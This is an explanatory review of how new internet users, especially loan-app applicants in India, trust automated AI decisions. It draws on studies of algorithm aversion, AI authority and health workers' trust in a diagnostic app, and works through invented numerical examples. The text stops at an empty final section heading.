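# New internet users' trust in automated AI decisions: calibration, onboarding, AI literacy and design for failure

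## Automated loan decisions, new internet users and what calibrated trust means

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines a decision about a person. Welfare offices, banks and the lenders behind instant loan apps use such systems. These phone apps offer small, short-term loans and approve or refuse applicants within minutes, usually with a machine-learning model. Many applicants are new to the internet. Researchers who study trust in AI examine how much these applicants trust such decisions, whether that trust matches the quality of the decisions, and what designers, lenders and regulators should do when it does not.

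Much of this research assumes a sceptical user whom designers have to win over. Ramesh, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability*, object that this assumption does not fit the Indian loan-app borrowers they interviewed, who readily accepted terms and decisions and often blamed themselves when something went wrong. If they are right, a design that helps sceptical users could harm those who already trust too much.

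### Who new internet users are

A new internet user is someone who first went online recently, often by smartphone. Researchers have no agreed cut-off for "recently". Some studies draw the line at two years of use and others at five. Popuri, Sanghi and colleagues (2026) set no cut-off when they interviewed 50 new users in urban India for *I Just Press Allow*. They recruited adults who owned and regularly used a smartphone but did not know what happens in the background. Other researchers use the terms "novice users", "emerging users" or "the next billion users". Dalberg's *Digital Access and Beyond* (2024) uses "Next Half Billion" for India's second wave of users, who are less well off than the urban people who came online before them.

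These labels overlap but do not cover exactly the same people, and none of them simply means "uneducated". Popuri and colleagues interviewed people whose education ranged from no formal schooling to postgraduate degrees. New users typically have little or no training with digital devices at school or work and are unfamiliar with screens full of text, and their working language is often not English.

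The United Nations agency for digital technologies, ITU (2026), estimated in November that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet, up from a revised 6.1 billion in 2025. Two billion remain offline. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries, and the share is 82% in cities but 63% in rural areas. Future new users will therefore come disproportionately from poorer and more rural places.

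GSMA, the mobile industry association, counts only people who use mobile internet on their own device. It put their number at 4.8 billion in September 2026. About 160 million joined in 2025, down from 190 million the year before. Another 3.1 billion people live within reach of mobile broadband but do not use it. Almost 90% of the growth in 2024 came from low- and middle-income countries, according to GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025). In those countries, the phone is the main and often the only way to get online, according to Devex's *Why are 3.4 billion people still offline?*

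According to GSMA's figures for 2024, a further 710 million people go online with a phone that they do not own or that someone else mainly uses. When a lender judges applicants by the data on their phones, the data from a shared phone describes several people.

### What happens in an instant loan application

Lenders keep their models secret, but Ramesh and colleagues reconstructed the usual sequence from the apps' privacy policies and from what borrowers told them. Their account describes India in the early 2020s. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, has since issued rules for digital lenders, so some details, especially those about permissions, may have changed.

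Once a loan applicant has installed the app and accepted its terms, the app requests permission to access data on the phone. Several apps in the study requested the photo gallery, the phone book, WhatsApp and Gmail contacts, location, text messages about money and a record of which other apps the person used. Each request looks optional on the screen, but a construction worker told Popuri and colleagues that a ride-hailing app would not open until she had allowed everything. Since then she has pressed "Allow" on every app. Other people leave the choice to a helper. A tailor in the same study went to a shopkeeper to get a loan app installed on her phone. When she noticed requests for the camera and text messages, he told her this was normal, and she did not ask again.

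The applicant then completes an identity check by entering a name, an address, a phone number, a tax number (the PAN) and the number from Aadhaar, India's national identity scheme, and taking a selfie. One borrower recalled having to turn his head to both sides, open his mouth and blink for the facial recognition software. These movements help show that a living person, not a photograph, is in front of the camera. The check establishes who is applying but not whether that person will repay, which is harder to determine.

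A bank would look at the applicant's credit history, which in India usually means a score from the credit bureau CIBIL. Many applicants have none. Before the central bank's rules came in, Rina Chandran reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation that, according to CIBIL, almost a quarter of monthly loan enquiries came from people without a credit history. Loan apps therefore use alternative data, which is any other information a lender uses to estimate whether a borrower will repay. The privacy policies that Ramesh and colleagues read list the phone's model, memory and storage, its SIM card and network operator, its location, and text messages from financial senders. Chandran's list includes social media activity, digital payments, the number of contacts and calling patterns. One credit information firm, CreditVidya, told her that its algorithm used "over 10,000 data points".

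A model produces a risk estimate from these data. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, describes the usual technique, supervised machine learning, as a way of predicting an outcome about a consumer from data on past consumers. The model is trained on the lender's records of earlier borrowers, including whether they repaid. It learns which combinations of traits went together with repayment, then turns a new applicant's traits into a score or a probability. TransUnion CIBIL described to Chandran an algorithm that assesses people with no credit history by drawing on the records of similar people who have one.

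The estimate describes people who resemble the applicant in the recorded traits, and it can mislead in several ways. Belton and colleagues distinguish wrong input data from flawed decision logic, such as failing to use a relevant fact about the person. A trait may also be a proxy for something else. Tarunima Prabhakar, a researcher at Carnegie India, told Chandran that a model that counts phone contacts would probably rate men as more creditworthy, because Indian men move about more freely than women and so know more people. Even with correct data and sound logic, the estimate is only a probability, and four in five people with a 20% risk of default will repay.

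To turn a probability into a decision, the lender needs a cut-off. Suppose it earns g on a loan that is repaid and loses L on one that is not. If the probability of repayment is q, lending is profitable on average when q × g exceeds (1 − q) × L, or when q is greater than L / (g + L). If the lender loses four times as much on an unpaid loan as it earns on a repaid one, the cut-off is 80%. It will then turn away people with a 75% chance of repaying, although three out of four of them would have repaid. Real lenders also weigh other things, but the cut-off still reflects the lender's gains and losses and not the harm a refusal does to the applicant.

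The lender can wrongly reject someone who would have repaid, or wrongly approve someone who cannot repay. Raising the cut-off increases wrongful rejections and reduces bad loans, and lowering it does the reverse. Bad loans show up in the lender's accounts within weeks, but the lender does not learn of a wrongful rejection unless the applicant complains, because someone who was refused never gets the chance to repay.

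The applicant sees only an offer or a refusal. The money can reach a borrower's bank account within minutes (one borrower remembered it taking five). According to Ramesh and colleagues, loans typically ran from 500 rupees, about $7, to 500,000 rupees, over 15 days to six months. Lenders often deducted 20–25% of the loan in processing fees and other charges before paying it out. Someone who borrows 5,000 rupees on those terms may receive 3,750 and still owe 5,000 plus interest, which ran at 15–35%. Lenders often gave no reason for a refusal. Karnav Shah, the founder of an Indian consumer rights group, told Chandran that bank customers can talk to the manager, but that with digital lenders there was "no one to ask for remedy".

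Repayment affects the next loan decision. One borrower described starting with 500 rupees and getting an offer of 1,000 after paying it back. Some apps showed a higher limit that would "unlock" as the current loan neared its end. Late payment brought daily penalties and could damage the borrower's credit score.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is the attitude that a system will serve one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one could be harmed. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting a system's decisions, following them or not contesting them. The construction worker who presses "Allow" relies on her apps in this sense, but she told Popuri and colleagues, "I feel like I'm not really choosing." They call this resigned consent. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't show that someone trusts a system, since they may go along with it only because they would otherwise have to do without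 the service.

Over-trust means trusting a system more than its performance and purpose justify, and under-trust means trusting it less than they justify. Purpose matters because a loan model can predict repayment very well and still serve the lender's interest rather than the borrower's. An applicant who treats a loan offer as expert advice that they can afford the loan over-trusts the system, even if its predictions are excellent. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is for the type of decision and person involved.

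People judge a system by their mental model of it, a working idea of how it reaches its results and when it goes wrong. An applicant who thinks a loan app just checks the form, as a clerk would, will respond to a refusal by looking for a typing mistake. One who knows that the software compares phone records with those of past borrowers can consider other explanations, including a bad comparison. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), a study of belief in AI predictions about personal behaviour, mental models often shaped people's belief in the predictions more than the system's actual performance did. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) links incomplete or inaccurate mental models to both over-reliance and under-reliance. Both papers concern people who receive predictions or advice, whereas a loan applicant receives a decision.

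A loan officer who receives an AI recommendation can compare it with the application and overrule it. Over months of handling hundreds of cases, the officer also finds out which borrowers defaulted. For the officer, calibration means knowing when to follow the recommendation and when to depart from it. The applicant has only one case, cannot see the data or the score, and hears of the decision after it has been made. The applicant can take or decline an offer, and can accept a refusal, contest it or try another lender. An officer's mistakes fall mostly on the lender or the customer, but applicants bear the consequences of their own. Advice on trust that works for officers may therefore be of little use to applicants, who need to know how likely it is that a refusal is wrong and whether it is worth doing anything about it.

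### An invented example

In this invented example, 1,000 people apply for a loan through an app. Of these, 700 would repay and 300 would not. The system approves 600 of those who would repay and 60 of those who would not.

| | System approves | System refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 600 | 100 (wrongful rejections) | 700 |
| Would not repay | 60 (wrongful approvals) | 240 | 300 |
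| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

The system is right about 600 + 240 = 840 of the 1,000 people, or 84%, and the lender could honestly advertise that figure. But 100 of the 340 people refused would have repaid, so a person who is refused has a 29% chance that the decision is wrong, nearly twice the 16% implied by the advertised figure. Among the 660 approvals, only 9% are wrong.

The share of refusals that are wrong also depends on the applicant group. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 applicants are first-time borrowers, and the system, which has less information about them, wrongly refuses 60 and rightly refuses 90. The other applicants then receive 190 refusals, of which 40 are wrong. A refusal is therefore wrong in 40% of cases for first-time borrowers and 21% for everyone else, while overall accuracy is still 84%. Trust based on the average would be too high for first-time borrowers.

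Whether to contest a refusal is a matter of expected gain. Let p be the chance that the rejection is wrong, r the chance that a review corrects a wrong one, b the benefit of getting the loan after all, and c the cost of contesting in time, travel and phone calls. Contesting pays when

p × r × b > c.

If r = 0.5, b = 2,000 rupees and c = 100 rupees, the break-even value of p is 100 / (0.5 × 2,000), or 10%. An applicant who puts p at 5% expects contesting to bring in 50 rupees and cost 100, and so does not contest. At the true value of 29%, the expected net gain is about 294 − 100 = 194 rupees. Applicants also know things about themselves that the system does not, so a refused applicant with steady wages and no debts should put p even higher. If all 340 refused applicants contested, reviews would correct 50 of the 100 wrongful rejections, worth 100,000 rupees, at a total cost of 34,000. If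 all 340 put p at 5%, nobody would contest, and the lender would have no sign that anything was wrong.

In this calculation, over-trust affects only p. The other terms matter just as much, and changing the applicant's beliefs will not change them. If r falls to 0.1, as for a lender that rarely reverses a decision, the expected benefit at the true error rate is about 59 rupees, well below the cost, and even an applicant with perfectly calibrated trust would stay silent. So would many people who need the 100 rupees for food today, whatever the average gain. Silence after a refusal may therefore come from misplaced faith in the system or from having no recourse, meaning no practical way to have the decision reviewed, corrected or compensated, and the two look the same from the outside.

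### Four views of what to do

One view is that people trust AI too little, and that designers should raise their trust so that they do not miss the benefits of systems that work. Another is that users' expectations should be corrected through onboarding guides, which explain before or during first use what a system does, how well it works and where it fails, and through AI literacy programmes, which teach in general what AI is, how it works and how to judge its output. Advocates of design for failure assume that trust is high and want lenders to find, limit and correct errors even when users suspect nothing. A fourth view is that the problem lies in the relationship between lender and borrower, because people who urgently need money and cannot get it elsewhere can hardly refuse harsh terms or contest a decision, however accurate their beliefs about the system.

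## The view that people trust AI too little

The case for raising trust begins with research comparing statistical formulas with human forecasters. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that formulas predicted better than people. Grove and colleagues later pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were 10% more accurate on average. Yet *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports that people given the choice often pick a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. Their follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), calls this a "major challenge" for organisations that want accurate forecasts. It cites Sanders and Manrodt's survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting, although those that did made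 fewer errors.

People with few options can lose a lot by staying away from a useful system. The invented loan app described earlier approves 600 of the 700 applicants who would repay. If distrust keeps a fifth of those 700 from applying, 140 people stay away, about 120 of whom the app would have approved. The app wrongly refuses 80 of the 560 who still apply, so distrust keeps more good borrowers from getting a loan than the model's mistakes do. People with a credit score can probably borrow elsewhere, but those without one may not be able to.

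Distrust of AI has also led to worse results in practice. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, describes a study by Awuah and colleagues of teacher screening in Ghana. Full automation did better than human evaluators with AI assistance, because the evaluators ignored the recommendations and went back to their own idiosyncratic grading. Xu and colleagues had a voice chatbot on a large truck-sharing platform disclose at the start of a call that it was an AI. Drivers' response rate fell by 11%, and they became less inclined to accept orders.

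### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm. In the first of their five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers. They used real business students' application data to forecast how well each student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model built on the same kind of data also made forecasts.

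The experimenters randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw after each one how far they and the model were from the true result. A second group saw only the model's results and a third only their own, while the fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the true result earned them a dollar.

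The model predicted the students' results better than the participants did. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the actual results, against 0.16 for the participants' forecasts, and in the first study, betting on the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on the human forecasts. But people who had watched the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. Seeing its mistakes lowered average confidence in it from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale, while seeing human mistakes barely changed confidence in the human forecasts. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to bet on it.

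The pattern held for 1,036 online participants who ranked US states by airline traffic, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also held when 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. In a smaller airline study, however, the effect was not statistically significant among participants who had seen the model perform better.

These participants learned the true answer after every practice forecast. Loan applicants don't, so they mostly lack the experience that produced aversion in the laboratory. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants in the original experiments who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. Later researchers nonetheless cited the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms.

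Logg and colleagues measured how far people move towards advice. A participant makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a second estimate. The weight on advice is the change in the estimate divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice:

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Half were told that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it was credited to the algorithm, and 30% when it was credited to people. The gap was similar for forecasts of song rankings (37% against 21%) and for guesses about whether one stranger would find another attractive (38%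 against 26%). When another group could choose their adviser, 39 of 52 chose the algorithm.

The belief that people distrust algorithms was common among experts too. The researchers also asked 119 academics, many of them specialists in judgement and decision-making, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, they expected participants to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's, but participants in the experiment gave it about 11 points less.

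Algorithm appreciation weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who make forecasts regularly also relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. The best evidence for under-trust therefore concerns people who have their own judgement to defend, so it applies more directly to loan officers than to loan applicants.

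More recent work has moved away from asking whether people generally distrust algorithms or defer to them. Irlenbusch concludes that people rely on algorithms selectively, depending on the task, the information they have and the institution behind the system. Ivanova-Stenzel found that participants made too little use of both human and AI agents, even when the agents were demonstrably better, which suggests that some apparent aversion to AI is a desire to keep control. Filiz and colleagues found that aversion declined as people got feedback on how the algorithm and the human compared. The same literature also contains evidence of over-reliance. Leib and colleagues found that people followed AI advice that promoted dishonesty about as much when they knew it came from AI as when they didn't.

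The remedy for low trust depends on its cause. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) separates aversion that comes from beliefs about an algorithm's ability from a dislike of choosing an algorithm. Better information could correct a mistaken belief, but it would do little for someone who knows the algorithm is good and still prefers to deal with a person. It isn't obvious that this preference needs correcting.

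### How the assumption entered design

If the evidence that people generally distrust AI was never that strong, the view's influence on design is partly explained by where the research was done. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, analysed 1,156 articles that measured people's trust in AI. Slightly more than 56% came from the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom, and 80.5% from the Global North. These figures are based on the corresponding author's country, so they are only a rough guide to where the participants lived. Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022), in *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, say that most earlier work took place where people are sceptical of AI, whereas their own respondents in India largely accepted its decisions.

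Some of the experiments also recruited only practised internet users. Dietvorst and colleagues found their airline forecasters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and Logg and colleagues used the same site for the attraction experiment. In the larger airline study, a question that checked whether people were reading the instructions screened out 217 of them. This check is sensible for data quality, but it would also remove many people who find a screen full of text difficult. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 students and other participants what an algorithm is, most gave a reasonable definition, such as a set of equations or a step-by-step procedure.

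Even surveys with a wider reach have this problem. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) used representative research panels in each country, but panel members answered online. Open's *In AI India Trusts* reports that 92% of the survey's Indian respondents used AI. A sample like that probably contains few people who have just come online, so it can't establish how much new users trust AI.

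The theories that researchers borrowed also favoured acceptance. Of the 128 most-cited articles that Benk and colleagues examined closely, 13 used the Technology Acceptance Model, which explains why people adopt a technology by how useful and easy to use they think it is. Another ten used a related theory of acceptance. Researchers using these models ask what would make more people use a system and treat trust as one way to increase use, but the models don't address whether people should use it.

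Consumer research often looks for design features, such as explanations, that raise trust, and counts adoption or purchase intentions as the desired outcome. Zanker tested whether users trusted a recommender system for spa resorts more, and were more inclined to use it, when it explained its suggestions. Outside consumer research, the most-cited article in the collection, by Ribeiro and colleagues, introduced a method for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. It measured trust with questions such as "would you trust this model prediction?" without defining the term.

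Benk and colleagues worry that trust has become "an additional performance metric" for developers to optimise. Trust scores are a flawed measure of success because they can rise while the system stays the same. On the truck-sharing platform, Xu and colleagues found that vocal fillers such as "um" and "er" softened drivers' reaction to learning that the caller was an AI. The fillers made the chatbot seem more socially present, but drivers learned nothing from them about the quality of its offers. A loan app could similarly raise its trust score and reduce complaints by wording its refusals more warmly, but 29% of the refusals in the invented example would still be wrong.

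### Caution among UK consumers

People in some places are wary of AI. For *AI Consumer Research*, commissioned by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK consumers online in April 2026. Of these, 68% were highly concerned that more AI in financial services would lead to misuse of their data, and 67% that it would leave them unprotected if something went wrong. When asked what would make them more likely to use AI for managing money, 24% chose none of the options. They were more likely to be older, on lower incomes and infrequent users of AI.

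Respondents were less willing to use an AI that could act more independently. They read about one that could look at their income, debts and past borrowing. If it only suggested options, such as a cheaper way to borrow, 35% said they would definitely or probably use it. This fell to 31% if it could act with their permission each time, and to 21% if it could act alone within goals they had set.

People on low incomes seemed less willing than others to use AI for financial services, but financially vulnerable people seemed more willing. Across all the financial services in the survey, 25% of people in households with less than £15,000 a year would use an AI that only made recommendations, compared with 48% of those with £100,000 or more. This gives some support to the worry that distrust keeps poorer people from getting services. But among consumers classed as financially vulnerable the share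 was 46%, compared with an average of 36%, and they were also keener than average on the version that acts alone.

Caution is under-trust only if the system deserves more trust. The most popular conditions for using AI were clear rules that protect the customer if something goes wrong (32%) and a proven record of accuracy (30%), both of which are reasonable. Consumers have reason to worry about protection, because someone in the UK who acts on investment advice from a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT has no formal route to redress. Only 40% of respondents knew this, and 41% of those who already used AI for personal finance believed that they had a right to complain or could go to the financial ombudsman.

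The FCA research also found that 21% of consumers use AI regularly and trust it to admit ignorance or to avoid misleading them. In this group, 39% thought they could complain if AI advice went wrong, compared with 18% of regular users who did not trust AI in these ways. If a campaign to raise trust moved people from the second group into the first without changing the law, more of them would be mistaken about their protection. All of this concerns AI that advises consumers or acts for them, but there is at least as much reason for caution about a model that works for the lender.

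### When trust reflects a poor alternative

High trust doesn't prove that a product is good either. Irlenbusch describes a field experiment in technology recruitment by Avery and colleagues, who told some job candidates that an AI would evaluate them. The share of women who completed their applications rose by about 30 percentage points relative to men. Pethig and Kroenung found that women were more likely to choose evaluation by an algorithm when the alternative was a man. Irlenbusch interprets these results as comparative trust, meaning that candidates may prefer the algorithm because they expect the human to be biased, without evidence that the algorithm is fair. In microlending, Hu and colleagues found that human lenders' biases can carry over into machine-learning models, so an applicant who uses an app to avoid a prejudiced loan officer may face the same prejudice there.

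Someone who has been refused by a bank and whose only other option is a moneylender might give a loan app the highest trust score, while someone with a credit card gives the same app, with the same error rates, a low one. The scores then depend more on each person's alternatives than on the app.

Those who think people trust AI too little can reply that the comparison is what matters to the borrower, because an app that makes mistakes may still be better than a bank that refuses everyone without a credit history. This is a good reason to use the app, but not to trust it more. A borrower who uses the app but doubts its refusals gets the same loans as one who trusts it completely, and is more likely to question a refusal that looks wrong.

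Many researchers who work on explanations would agree, and they can fairly object to being grouped with those who want trust to be as high as possible. Benk and colleagues identify a strand of research on AI-assisted decision-making that aims for appropriate trust. A quarter of the articles in their collection cite Lee and See's 2004 paper, which introduced the idea of calibrating trust in automation. Zhang and colleagues tested whether explanations and a display of the model's confidence helped people calibrate their trust. Belton and colleagues' UK experiment on credit explanations tested whether consumers could recognise a flawed decision, rather than whether they liked it.

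The assumption that people trust AI too little is therefore much stronger in research on adoption and consumer products than in research on explanations. Even so, the aim of calibrating trust has influenced how researchers measure it less than the citations suggest. Of the 128 most-cited articles, only six drew their hypotheses about trust in AI from a theory of trust, and 69% measured trust just once. A single measurement shows how much people trust a system at that moment, but not whether they would trust it less if it got worse. Studies of appropriate trust also mostly involve people who use AI to make decisions, such as loan officers, rather than people affected by those decisions, such as loan applicants, and measure success by how well the person and the AI perform together.

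## The evidence that new internet users trust AI decisions too much

Most of the evidence that new internet users trust AI too much comes from one study in India. Kapania and colleagues interviewed 32 people and surveyed 459 about AI decisions, including loan approval. Half of the interviewees had been online for two years or less, which is rare in research on trust in AI. The study came out in 2022, before ChatGPT, so respondents got their ideas about AI from other sources.

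Survey respondents rated how accepting they would be of AI decisions on a five-point scale. Kapania and colleagues counted anyone who chose the midpoint, "moderately accepting", or higher as accepting the decision.

| Survey result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Respondents who accept AI decisions overall | 79.2% |
| Loan approval: average rating | 3.46 out of 5 |
| Loan approval: at or above the midpoint | 76.2% |
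| Loan approval: below the midpoint | 23.8% |
| Loan approval: above the midpoint (lowest share consistent with the other figures) | 35% |

The last row follows from the rows above it. Let h be the share of respondents who chose 4 or 5 for loan approval. This share is smallest if everyone below the midpoint chose 2 and everyone above it chose 5. The average is then

0.238 × 2 + (0.762 − h) × 3 + h × 5 = 3.46,

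which gives h = 0.35. At least 35% of respondents were therefore clearly willing to let AI decide on a loan, and the true share could be as high as 76%. Up to 41% may have been only moderately accepting. Most respondents didn't reject the idea, but the figures don't show that three-quarters of them embraced it.

Kapania and colleagues found that people accept AI's power to influence what they do without adequate evidence of what the system can do, and they call this "AI authority." AI authority differs slightly from over-trust. A borrower who trusts a loan app because of an advertisement has poor grounds for that trust, but the app may still be as good as the borrower thinks.

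### How interviewees thought AI decides

The interviewees tended to think of AI as a set of fixed rules that a machine applies to a person's own documents. They put its accuracy at about 95% and saw no motive for it to cheat. A loan app that worked this way would check an applicant's documents against the lender's conditions and treat applicants with the same documents alike. A refused applicant would have to conclude that they had failed a condition or submitted a bad document.

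An instant loan app judges applicants by how well similar borrowers repaid their loans, so it may refuse someone whose papers are in order. The lender can also retrain the model or change the approval cut-off, so the same application might succeed one month and fail the next.

The belief that an app is 95% accurate can mislead an applicant even when it is true. In the earlier example, 700 of the 1,000 applicants would repay. If a better app decides 950 cases correctly, wrongly refusing 40 people and wrongly approving 10, it refuses 330 people in all, and 12% of those refusals are wrong. Someone who hears "95% accurate" will probably assume that a refusal has a 5% chance of being wrong. With the gains and losses assumed earlier, contesting is worthwhile when that chance is above 10%, so this applicant would accept a refusal that was worth contesting.

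The interviewees were partly right about cheating, because applicants don't have to bribe an app. But the lender sets the cut-off and the charges, so an applicant who assumes that the app is impartial is overlooking the lender's interest in the outcome.

### Faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude

Kapania and colleagues describe four attitudes that make people more tolerant of a system's failures and so more vulnerable to harm. The first, which they call faith, is confidence in AI that doesn't depend on having seen it perform well. A borrower with faith in a loan app might take the largest amount on offer, assuming the app has calculated what they can afford.

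Forgiveness means excusing the system when it goes wrong. Someone wrongly refused a loan, for example, might decide that the app is still learning and try again next month. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments were much less forgiving of a statistical model, but unlike loan applicants, who can't approve their own loans, they could bet on their own forecasts instead of the model's.

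People who blame themselves look for the cause of a bad outcome in something they did. A refused applicant may suspect that they sent a blurred photograph of their identity card or entered a wrong digit in their tax number. Looking at one's own situation first is often sensible. In the earlier example, 240 of the 340 people refused would not have repaid, so most refusals reflected something about the applicant. Self-blame becomes over-trust when the applicant no longer considers that the system might be wrong. It can also affect what people learn from a failure.

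Gratitude can also discourage complaints. Some loan-app borrowers feel indebted to the lender, and someone who got money from an app after a bank turned them away may pay a mistaken penalty without protest, even if they know the app makes mistakes. The lender sees the same lack of complaints whether borrowers are grateful or have too much faith in the app's accuracy, but correcting beliefs about accuracy would help only those with too much faith.

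### Sources of AI authority

Kapania and colleagues trace AI authority partly to people's experience of bad institutions. An applicant who has had to bribe a bank clerk may see an app as fair simply because it requires no bribe. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) describes similar reasoning in earlier studies from South Africa and Mozambique. People in those studies recognised the risks of AI but were still optimistic about it, partly because they believed it could ease severe problems in local administration.

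Preferring an app to a corrupt official can be reasonable. Suppose a loan is worth 2,000 rupees to someone who would repay it, and a clerk will approve it for a bribe of 500, leaving the borrower with a gain of 1,500. The app in the earlier example approves 600 of the 700 people who would repay, so applying there is worth about 1,714 rupees on average. The app is the better choice even for someone who knows that it wrongly refuses one good borrower in seven. If the bribe were 200 rupees, the clerk would be the better choice. An applicant may therefore prefer AI because bribes are high, without being mistaken about the app.

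Optimistic stories about AI are a weaker basis for trust. Many people in India see AI as something to aspire to, and a loan applicant who has heard that it will modernise the country may assume that any app advertised as using AI is advanced. But the story contains no information about the lender's error rate.

People also extend trust from other technology that has served them well. Someone whose phone payments always arrive might expect a loan app to be just as dependable. Years of successful payments are good evidence that the payment system works, because a shopkeeper says at once when a payment fails. But they are almost no evidence about credit decisions, where a person who is wrongly refused a loan gets no sign of the error.

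The remaining source is a lack of alternatives. A street vendor without a credit history may accept an app's decision because no other lender will consider an application. Like the construction worker who pressed "Allow", the vendor doesn't have to believe the app is any good, but might still give the same answer on a five-point acceptance scale as someone who trusts AI completely.

### Problems with the acceptance figures

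The survey questions were hypothetical, and people may be calmer about an imagined loan refusal by an AI than a real one. But someone who urgently needs money may also accept treatment that they would reject in a survey. We can't tell which effect is larger without a record of what respondents did after a real decision.

Respondents also had to have heard of AI to take part. This is reasonable for a survey about AI, but it excludes many of the people who know least about the technology and who may be the newest to the internet.

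Comparisons between countries are harder still. People in some cultures tend to agree more with whatever a questionnaire puts to them. People also judge themselves against those around them. Someone who is more doubtful about AI than their enthusiastic neighbours may choose a low number, while someone with the same opinion in a sceptical country would choose a high one. An average of 3.46 in India therefore can't be compared directly with a lower average in Germany.

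Translation also makes answers about trust harder to compare. Amugongo and colleagues point out that the Yoruba word "gbekele", which translators use for trust, means dependability. The Tswana word "tshepa" means an expectation that others will behave responsibly. When asked about trust in a system, a Yoruba speaker may therefore rate its performance, while a Tswana speaker may rate the conduct of the people behind it.

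In their survey of 459 people, Kapania and colleagues found no significant link between how long people had used the internet and how far they accepted AI decisions. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that new users are especially trusting. Acceptance may be high among Indian internet users generally, or the newest users may have dropped out of the sample because most of them hadn't heard of AI. The survey may also have been too small to detect a modest effect of experience. But without its support, the claim rests on interviews with 16 recent users, which can't establish how common an attitude is.

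### Health workers in rural India

Some of the best evidence about people with little experience of smartphones comes from health care. In *It cannot do all of my work*, Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh by telephone in the summer of 2020. These workers are village women with basic medical training who give advice and simple care door to door. Four had no smartphone, and another ten had used one for a year or less. Asked what they understood by artificial intelligence, all 21 said they knew nothing about it or hadn't heard of it. A survey restricted to people who had heard of AI would probably have missed many of them.

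Before the interview, each woman watched a video of about two and a half minutes. In it, a health worker scans a sick baby with a phone camera, an AI app diagnoses pneumonia, and the worker gives the baby antibiotics. The script included the caveat that the app usually works but sometimes makes mistakes. Because interviewees often praise whatever a researcher shows them, the team made two versions. Eight women saw a mother who was enthusiastic about the app, while 13 saw one who distrusted it. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

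Seventeen of the 21 interviewees said they would trust the app and believe it was correct. When asked whom they would believe if the app contradicted their own diagnosis, six chose the app. Many also expected the app to do far more than the video had shown. Interviewees thought it might detect diarrhoea, coronavirus, pregnancy problems or cancer, because they reasoned that an app that could diagnose pneumonia must be able to diagnose other things.

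One woman, whom the researchers call Divija, said she could not understand how an app could determine a child's condition. She also said, "The app is a machine, hence it is trustworthy." Her reasoning closely matches Kapania and colleagues' idea of AI authority, since she trusted the app without knowing how it worked or having seen it tested. This reasoning also resembles the transfer of trust from other technology, because she compared the app to a screening machine.

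Even so, Divija expected to know from experience when the app was wrong, as did 14 of the other women. Only one considered that she might miss a wrong diagnosis. Many planned to handle mistakes by running the scan again, and several would repeat it until the app agreed with them.

With this plan, the workers are too confident in their own ability to catch errors. Suppose a worker has misjudged a baby's condition, and the app has a 10% chance of being wrong on each scan, independently of the others. The chance that it wrongly agrees with her at least once in three scans is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If something about the baby causes the app to make the same error every time, repeating the scan won't help. Okolo and colleagues suspected that, in practice, workers might not challenge the app's result.

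*We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a later study of training for health workers in rural India, describes the findings in stronger terms, saying that the workers often treated AI output as infallible. Some did speak that way, but only six would have put the app's judgement above their own, and 19 thought patients would trust the health worker more than the app. The six may have been right to favour the app. Diya, one of the women, said she would believe it because she might have made the mistake herself. The app was fictional, so its accuracy cannot be compared with hers.

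Health workers can also welcome AI for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports earlier research finding that workers valued AI output because it gave their advice to patients more authority, even when the workers couldn't follow the explanation. Several of the women in Uttar Pradesh likewise hoped that families would take a diagnosis more seriously if a machine confirmed it. A loan applicant gets no such benefit from the app's authority, which may even make a refusal harder to dispute with relatives who think the computer must be right.

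### Trust and distrust in other countries

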